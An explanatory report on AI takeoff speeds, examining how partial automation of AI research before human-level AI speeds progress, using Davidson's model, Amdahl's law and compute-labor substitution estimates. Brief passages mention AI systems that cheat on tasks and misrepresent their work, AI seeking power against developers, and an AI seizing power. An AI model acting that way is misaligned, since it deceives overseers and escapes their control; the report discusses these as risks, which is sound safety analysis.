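# Does automating AI research before human-level AI make a fast or slow takeoff safer or more dangerous?

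## What do fast takeoff, slow takeoff and human-level AI mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from clearly useful but below human level to far above it. Forecasters and safety researchers have argued for years over how long that period will last and how suddenly it will begin. The argument has become less abstract because AI companies now use each model to help build the next. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) a day (OpenAI, 2026). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies.

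Full automation means AI that can do all the work of AI research without human researchers. No model can do this yet, and *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecast from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a bit under a 30% chance of it by the end of 2028. So there may well be several years in which models that can do only part of the work speed up the arrival of their successors, which this report calls early automation. Early automation could help people working on AI safety by giving them capable assistants sooner, or hurt them by shortening the time they have left.

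The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could also design better machines than humans can. Each new machine would be a better designer than the last, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

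Good's loop starts with a machine already above human level, but a weaker first stage can begin much earlier, with the early automation of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the chain that Good left implicit, in which one AI builds a second and the second builds a third. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement, even when humans still do almost all of the work.

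### What there is to automate

A new model starts with ideas: somebody thinks of a different network design, say, or a better source of training data. Engineers turn the idea into code and test it in experiments, often on small models. The changes that survive go into a training run, the long computation that produces the new model, which can take three months or more according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

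AI can speed up some parts of AI research more than others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, and a later milestone for an AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. Between the two milestones, AI can code experiments quickly, but people still have to choose which are worth running, and running them still takes computing time.

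Those chips, with the data centers and electricity behind them, are called compute. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Progress also comes from better algorithms, which get the same performance from fewer calculations and so have the same effect as extra chips. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. For example, if a company's training compute grows fourfold in a year (two six-month doublings) and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute grows eightfold.

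AI can speed up work on both hardware and software, but the software gains pay off much sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new hardware typically has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. It is harder to say how much extra research labor would achieve with the same chips. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suggest imagining an AI company with the same total compute as a real one but far fewer researchers and far less time. Anyone who expects that company to make much less algorithmic progress than the real one should also expect a company with a great many automated researchers to make much more.

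### Human level

"Human-level AI" does not refer to a single threshold. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for an AI system, or a collection of them, that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. These include any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's work includes the cognitive task of diagnosing a leak, but turning the wrench is not a cognitive task. "Readily" means that organizations could fit the AI into their work within a year, at a profit, if they made it a priority.

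*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition: systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the paper discusses, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116.

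Full automation of AI research is narrower than either, and it may well come first. Chan and colleagues argue this is because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. A model could replace every AI researcher and still be worse than good lawyers or doctors at their work. Full automation is the milestone that matters most for the pace of progress, because after that no step of the research has to wait for a human.

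### When the clock starts

Authors who disagree about the speed of takeoff are often timing different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts the clock at human-level AI and stops it at superintelligence. A slow takeoff on this clock takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the model behind these labels as a ratio:

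rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects a "crossover" somewhere above human level, after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself.

Before crossover, the feedback can be tiny. The guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Early automation of AI research is a much stronger version of the same effect, but nearly all of it happens before the takeoff begins, as Bostrom defines it.

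Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does. He starts the clock once AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it at 100%, weighting each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of all the workers concerned. In a review of Davidson's work, the blog Astral Codex Ten reports a best guess of about three years for this interval, followed by 1 to 12 months from AGI to superintelligence. Bostrom would count only the second period and call it a moderate takeoff. The blog's author had earlier called the same kind of forecast a slow takeoff.

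The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the group's estimate that it would take 1.5 years to get from there to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, provided a company proceeds at full speed without regulation. The group's own model extends to superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gives a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

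In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic output rather than on the machines themselves. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the recent rate is about 3%.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies this test to estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC, checking whether each doubling followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. It found two exceptions, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years. That is some evidence against a fast takeoff, though not much if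 one thinks AI that can do research is as big a change as farming was.

### Speed and continuity

A curve can be smooth and still be steep. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than its neighbors. If AI went from performing a fifth of all cognitive tasks to performing all of them in three years, progress would involve no jump, but most institutions would still struggle to keep up. In Ord's mathematical example, capability *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A*. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it never jumps or reaches infinity at a finite date.

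Conversely, a new method might take AI past human researchers almost overnight, after which progress is slow for a decade because hardware or data runs short. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" camp that expects a decade or more between full automation of research and superintelligence, regardless of how full automation arrives.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on which metric one plots. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in this dispute, replies that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which metric to graph. People often use one word for both speed and continuity. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* observes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff" and probably means slow and continuous.

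In a fast takeoff, most of the change happens within months or less, after earlier AI systems have had only modest effects. In a slow takeoff, earlier systems already change the world a great deal, so capability and impact rise gradually, though perhaps still within a few years.

### Capabilities and impact

Davidson distinguishes between how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence (capabilities takeoff) and how quickly its effect on the world grows (impact takeoff). In the report, impact takeoff might run from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output to when it brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution, with economic growth perhaps ten times faster.

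A capabilities takeoff can be faster or slower than the impact takeoff. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, making the impact takeoff slow even if the capabilities takeoff is fast. Or regulation might hold back almost all economic use until an AI with goals of its own seizes power, so that capabilities grow for years before the impact arrives all at once. Physical limits can also restrict the impact. In the growth model that Davidson uses, even infinite cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold if the stock of machines, buildings and technology stayed fixed.

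This makes economic output an awkward measure of AI progress. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually and still count as fast under Christiano's test, because AI is too small a part of the economy to show in total output until late. In a hypothetical example, AI starts at 1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 107, 130, 233 and 736 at the end of each successive year. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, when output has grown by only about half over the previous four years. The takeoff therefore counts as fast, although AI grew at the same rate throughout.

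Early automation of AI research mainly affects AI capabilities. A company can use its own models to do much of its research while the rest of the economy barely changes. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the gains until the company decided to deploy them.

### Why a fast takeoff is usually thought more dangerous

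A fast takeoff is more dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to notice problems and fix them. Davidson's first example is warning shots, meaning clear evidence of danger that comes while people can still respond, such as an AI caught seeking power against its developers' wishes. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, probably gains most from systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to study those. Ord adds that faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. Some defenses also can't be sped up much. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture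 a vaccine and give it to each recipient. On the other hand, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* observes that in a fast takeoff whoever has the AI first controls the whole process and could do everything right without having to lobby a government, though this helps only if that actor is both careful and well prepared.

### Four cases

In principle, earlier models could help with AI research a lot or a little in either a fast or a slow takeoff, which gives four cases.

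| | Little early automation | Much early automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Earlier models do little for AI research or for the wider economy. Then a new insight carries AI far past human level within months. | Earlier models do a large share of the research inside AI companies, with modest effects outside. Soon after full automation, capability leaps within months. |
| **Slow takeoff** | Earlier models transform much of the economy, but AI research remains mostly human work until late. | Earlier models transform the economy and speed up AI research together, and each generation takes over somewhat more of the work. |

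Davidson's forecast belongs in the bottom right cell. The bottom left is the hardest to picture, since a model good enough to remake law or medicine could presumably help an AI company too. People would probably have to deliberately keep such models out of AI research, and Ord lists company policies, industry practice and legislation among the possible ways to restrict recursive self-improvement.

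The effect of early automation on safety is the difference in safety between a takeoff with early automation and one of the same speed without it. Comparing a fast takeoff with a slow one answers a different question. The two questions are easy to confuse because early automation may itself affect the speed of takeoff.

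## How do models below human level speed up AI research?

A model that cannot do a researcher's whole job can still take over parts of it. Researchers spend the time they save on the rest, so the next model arrives sooner. If that model can take over more of the work, the one after it arrives sooner still. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence described this loop when the evidence was still anecdotal, such as a machine-learning researcher who had put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

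Models take over some parts of research faster than others. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) find that coding agents are widely used to build experiments. They find little data on whether AI can oversee a large training run, which requires rules of thumb and on-the-spot fixes.

Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the strengths of these two effects to get the strength of the feedback loop, so the loop is weak if either effect is. Even a working loop may not sustain itself, because the easy ideas get used up and each new improvement takes more effort. They calculate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise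 research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. Below the threshold, early automation speeds up progress, but sustaining the pace still requires growth in chips and staff.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a new model takes 100 days of human work, and AI learns to do 20 of those days' work instantly. People need 80 days for the rest, so progress runs 100/80 = 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes instant and the rest is unchanged,

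progress multiplier = 1 / (1 − *f*)

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. If the automated work takes almost no time, the multiplier is 1 divided by the share of work humans still do, so automating 40% of the work gives 1.67 and automating 90% gives 10. This is a case of Amdahl's law from computer engineering.

Automating the first 10% of the work in a 100-day project saves ten days and raises the speed multiplier only from 1 to 1.11. Going from 80% to 90% also saves ten days, but it doubles the multiplier from 5 to 10. If the last 10% can't be automated, the multiplier can't exceed 10, however good AI becomes at the rest.

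The formula assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. If a team has eight researchers who choose experiments and two programmers who code them, replacing the programmers with AI makes the team cheaper. It makes the team faster only if the programmers can help choose experiments or if the researchers had been waiting for code.

Running more copies of a model may not help with the tasks it can't do. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that standard economic growth models assume enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Applied to AI research, they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats the share of tasks AI can do separately from the amount of AI labor.

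The amount of AI labor matters too, since no automated task is instant. In Tadepalli's model, a company with 100 researchers and enough computing power to run AI equivalent to another 300 cannot exceed four times its original research effort. That limit holds even if AI can do 90% of the tasks, for which the simple formula gives a factor of 10.

In another respect the simple formula is too pessimistic, because it treats every task as indispensable. A thousand cheaply coded trial runs might reveal what a researcher with better taste would have guessed. Economists describe this kind of trade with the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how readily one input can replace another. At zero the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. If *σ* is the elasticity between research tasks, unlimited AI labor on a share *f* of them can multiply research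 effort by at most

(1 / (1 − *f*))^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

When *σ* = 0, this reduces to the simple formula. Tadepalli's baseline for *σ* is 0.61, which would allow up to 1.8 times the effort at 20% automation and 3.7 times at 40%. But that baseline comes from a model of the whole economy, and Tadepalli's range for *σ* runs from 0 to 0.83.

Davidson's guesses in 2023 were much closer to the simple formula. Davidson expected that by the time AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, it would be doing 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research. Davidson guessed that 20% would speed research up about 1.3 times and 40% about 1.8 times, compared with 1.25 and 1.67 from the formula. Davidson gave a 15% chance of a speedup below 1.3 and a 30% chance of one above 1.8.

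How soon AI can do the last tasks depends on how research work divides between short tasks and long ones. Tadepalli estimates this division using tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. On Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. If humans still do half the work, three doublings would cut their share to 20%, then 8%, then 3%, and raise the simple multiplier from 2 to about 30. At the pace since 2023, about 131 days per doubling, this would take a little more than a year.

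That illustration is probably too fast, because a model that succeeds at a task half the time has not automated it, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the same three doublings would bring the multiplier to about 6. Even so, most of the speed-up would come in the last few steps.

### Davidson's model

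*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarizes a simulation of the whole AI industry that includes the loop. The simulation extends an earlier forecast, Bio Anchors, which starts from the amount of computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms lower this requirement every year while the largest training runs grow, and AGI becomes possible once the largest run reaches the required amount. Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's simulation, they improve faster when companies spend more on research, and AI does a growing share of that research.

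Davidson's model uses effective compute to determine how many tasks AI can automate. His median guess was that AGI would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms. AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times fewer, or 10^32. The model interpolates between those two points, so each increase in effective compute automates a few more tasks.

In each round of the simulation, companies and governments spend money on chip research, algorithm research and training runs. This spending raises effective compute, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. With more effective compute, AI can automate more tasks, including tasks in hardware and software research, and this AI labor adds to human labor in the next round.

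Increased investment would strengthen this feedback loop. Davidson estimated that 20% automation could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, the world was spending roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. Investors would have good reason to spend much more, and companies could devote a larger share of the world's chips to training.

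The 10,000-fold gap is a guess, and Davidson gives reasons why it could be smaller or larger. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If a chimpanzee could not do 20% of human cognitive tasks, tripling the size of a model might be enough to get from 20% to 100%. Developers usually increase training data along with model size, so this would take only about ten times the compute. The gap could be larger because AI might do the first 20% of tasks by exploiting strengths such as memory and tirelessness, and still be far from doing the rest. Machines may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating everything. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model ranks all AI systems on a single scale of effective compute, so it can account for such uneven abilities only through the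 size of the gap.

Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year in this period, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes nearly six years at fivefold growth a year and two years at a hundredfold. Davidson's median of about three years implies roughly 22-fold growth a year.

In the simulation, AI's own contribution to research shortens the interval from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5. This is more than the initial multiplier of 1.3 or 1.8 because the multiplier grows during the interval.

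A simple calculation, which is not Davidson's, shows how. A human-pace year is the progress that human researchers would make in a year without AI. The calculation assumes that the gap is 7.5 human-pace years wide, that AI takes over tasks at an even rate across the gap, and that the multiplier is 1/(1 − *f*). At the start, a human-pace year takes 0.8 calendar years. By the end it takes almost no time, and the average is 0.4. The whole gap takes three years instead of 7.5, or 2.5 times faster. Going from 20% to 60% automation takes two years and three months, and going from 60% to 100% takes nine months. The exact match with Davidson's result is partly luck, since the simulation also includes hardware, spending and diminishing returns.

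### The 2023 forecast and progress since

Davidson thought in 2023 that AGI was unlikely by 2030. AI's economic impact was then below $100 billion a year, which suggested to Davidson that AI could not readily automate even 1% of the world's cognitive tasks.

In 2023, AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, according to Chan and colleagues. The best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That is already above the 20% in Davidson's lower guess for AI research, although it is one company's rating of its own work, and doing work under supervision is not quite what Davidson meant by automation.

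The inputs to the model have also grown faster than the rates Davidson cited. The estimates available in 2023 were for image recognition, where algorithmic efficiency was estimated to double every 10 to 16 months, or grow 1.7- to 2.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list later estimates for language models, which put efficiency growth at about threefold a year for the main stage of training and between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year.

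Multiplying these gives growth in effective compute of roughly 12- to 50-fold a year. The range is crude because the estimates measure algorithmic progress in different ways. At those rates, a 10,000-fold gap would close in about two and a half to four years without further acceleration. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* also reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a company can afford far more AI labor.

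This evidence makes Davidson's dates look too late. It doesn't directly test the 2.5-fold result, which depends on the width of the gap and how well AI labor substitutes for human labor. But in Davidson's model, takeoff is faster when AGI arrives earlier. If AGI needed only about 10^31 calculations with 2020 algorithms, Davidson's probability of a takeoff in under three years would rise from about 50% to about 70%.

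### Training time and checking

A model cannot help build its successor until its own long training run is over. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson suggested that a company whose AI was making software progress extremely fast could shorten its training runs. If better algorithms had multiplied effective compute by 10,000, the company could train for one month instead of three and still increase the run's effective compute about 3,300-fold.

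Before full automation, that is a much worse trade. When algorithms improve threefold a year, giving up a factor of three to save two months means losing a year of algorithmic progress. Other improvements don't require the wait. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further training, often takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and better prompts or software tools may take no training. A company can therefore make its AI assistants more useful between major training runs, though it is unclear how much more useful.

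People also have to check the AI's work. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they did. As AI takes over more of the research, people may spend more of their time checking that experiments were sound. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that faster automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. People who no longer do the research themselves may also get worse at spotting mistakes.

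Even quick checks greatly reduce the speed-up once AI does most of the work. If checking a task takes a fifth of the time a person would have needed to do it, the multiplier falls from 1/(1 − *f*) to 1/(1 − 0.8*f*).

| Share of work AI does | Multiplier without checking | Multiplier with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 |

When 20% of the work is automated, checking the AI's output hardly slows research. At 99%, people spend almost all their time checking, so automating more of the original tasks gains very little. AI could do some of the checking, and it leaves detailed logs that make its work easier to audit than a person's. A company could also check less, which would make research faster but less safe. Davidson mentions in his talk that requiring human approval for decisions about safety, ethics or the law could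 also slow research, and that companies might sensibly keep this requirement.

### Compute for experiments

Davidson considered the need for experiments the strongest objection to the idea that software progress could be very fast. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, and that takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product, and the rest for final training runs.

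Suppose a company has 100 chips and each experiment uses ten of them for a week, so it can run ten experiments a week. If AI gives the company ten times as much research labor, but that labor only produces more ideas to test, the company still runs ten experiments a week. But the company might also use the extra labor to redesign the experiments so that each needs two chips, and then it could run fifty a week. It would then be substituting labor for compute. Davidson's examples of this include catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, and analyzing the results more carefully.

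A standard formula from economics turns this into numbers. If *L* is research labor, *K* is compute, and both are equal to 1 today, then

speed of progress = (0.5 *K*^*ρ* + 0.5 *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1/(1 − *ρ*). With compute fixed, adding labor can raise speed without limit if the elasticity is 1 or more, but only up to a ceiling if it is below 1. The table applies the formula with compute held at today's level.

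| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

Giving labor and compute equal weight is an assumption too, and compute may deserve more. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini program would be about five times faster with ten times the compute. If ten times as much of both inputs would make it ten times faster, and the elasticity is 1, then compute's weight is about 0.7, and ten times the labor alone would only double the program's speed. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives compute a similar weight, about two-thirds.

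### The dispute over substitution

Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that limited compute would soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Among the software fields they considered, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the progress depends on the compute. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 from American manufacturing. With that value, they say, the acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

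They add that automation had already taken over much of the programming in research, first through software libraries and then through AI tools, without dramatically speeding up research. This was a reasonable point in early 2025, but AI then wrote only a few percent of the approved code at Anthropic. By May 2026 it wrote over 80%, so the more serious test of their point came after they made it.

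Davidson's reply for the research group Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that manufacturing estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while full automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The reply mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times.

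In the reply, Davidson also questions the ceilings on the speedup that low elasticities imply. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make today's software progress six times faster. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10x implausible and doubts one below 30x, and so thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Davidson formed this judgment partly by talking to AI researchers, and admits that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling.

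The last objection Davidson lists, in roughly ascending order of importance, is that AI can improve by several routes, some of which don't need compute-heavy experiments. For example, researchers might learn enough from small experiments or build better software around an existing model. Limited compute would have to hold back every route to stop the acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behavior. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. A large shift toward compute would mean that compute and employees are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which means there is no ceiling.

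They then assumed instead that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the latest models. Although chips had become cheaper, the price of an experiment that size had risen, and faster than salaries. With this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra compute.

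Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because the only ratio they had came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate for experiments at OpenAI in the same year suggests a very different ratio. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but they could not check that it had. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

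The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already predict some features of large models from very small ones. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so a small test would have understated its benefits. However, Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over ten years. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over that period, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero.

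Most of the remaining range of elasticities makes little difference to early automation. With ten times today's research labor, an elasticity of 0.71 gives a speed-up of 2.4 and an elasticity of 1 gives 3.2. The two diverge widely only when AI supplies hundreds or thousands of times as much labor, which matters mainly for progress after full automation. If the elasticity is close to zero, earlier models can speed up only the improvements that need no large experiments, such as better prompts and tools. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could estimate the elasticity by giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute, or, much more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

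## Does an early speed-up leave a smaller jump when research is fully automated?

Full automation would be a large step up from research by humans alone, but a smaller one from research that AI already speeds up. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, made this point in 2026, arguing that six months before full automation, AI systems would already be speeding up research substantially and would have made many of the easiest improvements. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives rough numbers for the same idea. If full automation makes software progress 30 times as fast as it is now, earlier systems may already have made it 10 times as fast, in which case full automation would only triple the speed.

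### A four-year example

Suppose that full automation is four years of work away at human pace, and that fully automated research runs 10 times as fast. If earlier models give no help, full automation takes four calendar years, and then the pace jumps tenfold.

Suppose instead that earlier models do help, though not at first. The first human-pace year takes a calendar year. AI then doubles the pace for the next two human-pace years, which together take one calendar year, and quadruples it for the last, which takes three months.

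| | No early help | Early help |
|---|---|---|
| Time until full automation | 4 years | 2.25 years |
| Pace just before | 1 | 4 |
| Pace just after | 10 | 10 |
| Size of the jump | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Time until 10 further human-pace years of progress | 5 years | 3.25 years |

Early help shrinks the jump to a quarter of its size, but it also brings everything forward by 21 months. Someone who starts preparing at the end of the first year has three years left without early help and 15 months with it. These figures don't show whether the smaller jump improves safety enough to make up for the lost preparation time.

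The size of the jump in the early-help case also depends on how far back one looks. Eight months before full automation, research is running at twice human pace, so the jump from there to ten times human pace is fivefold. Over the whole year before full automation, AI and people together make as much progress as people alone would make in 2.5 years. In the year after, AI makes 10 years' worth, a fourfold increase.

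### What the earlier models use up

The example assumes that fully automated research runs at the same pace whatever came before. It might run more slowly if earlier models had already used up the easy improvements.

Without early automation, human researchers would still use up the easy improvements, only later. If full automation requires a certain level of software, the improvements left at that point should be much the same whether people or AI found the earlier ones. Early automation changes what remains partly by changing how much hardware there is. A company that reaches full automation sooner has had less time to add chips, so it needs better software to get there, which leaves fewer improvements to find.

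The four-year example shows roughly how much better the software would be. Forethought assumes that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) from hardware and half from software. Without early help, four years of progress means 100 times as much hardware and 100 times better software. With early help, hardware has time to grow only about 13-fold, so the software has to be about 750 times better to make up the difference. When full automation arrives, the software is therefore 7.5 times better than it would have been without early help, and correspondingly closer to whatever limits it has.

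Earlier models may also use up some of the improvements that need a lot of labor but little insight. An AI company could always rewrite more of its low-level code or track down more bugs, but its engineers have more valuable work to do. If AI labor became abundant all at once, progress would jump as AIs cleared years of this backlogged work. Coding agents that arrive earlier clear some of it in advance.

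Greenblatt gives an example of such a delay in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview. In hindsight, researchers could probably have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to reason step by step and got interesting results in mathematics. But the technique depended on many fiddly implementation details that nobody had worked out. With more labor and fewer bugs, people might have found it sooner.

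The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suspects that few easy ideas will be left by 2030. Patel compares the discovery of scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute, to Descartes introducing coordinates, and expects later progress in AI to look more like the frontier of modern mathematics. Greenblatt replies that AI research depends less than mathematics on deep abstractions, that improvements can usually be combined, and that researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal. Greenblatt expects the work remaining in 2030 to be mostly complicated engineering and good intuitions about experiments. That would leave plenty for automated researchers to do, but earlier models can also start on this kind of work.

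### The growth equation

After full automation, progress speeds up if the extra research labor from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if it doesn't.

Forethought models this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Let *S* be the level of software, with the units chosen so that doubling *S* is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. Then

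d*S*/d*t* = *a* (*L*^*α* *C*^(1 − *α*))^*λ* *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *L* is research labor and *C* is the fixed amount of compute for experiments. The weight *α* measures how much labor matters relative to compute. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The constant *a* sets the overall pace.

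When AI does all the research, labor is proportional to software. Putting *L* = *S* (up to a constant) into the equation and dividing by *S* gives

growth rate of software ∝ *S*^(*λα* − *β*)

Growth speeds up if *λα* is greater than *β*, so it is convenient to define

*r* = *λα* / *β*

This number, *r*, is the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and continues at a constant rate if it is exactly 1. A software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, requires *r* to stay above 1 for a while.

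With Forethought's middle values (*α* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.25), *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of software speeds up progress by only about 3.5% under full automation. With the same values but no feedback from software to labor, progress would slow by 16% after each doubling unless a company hired more people. Early automation already offsets part of this slowdown, since some of the labor comes from AI and grows as the software improves.

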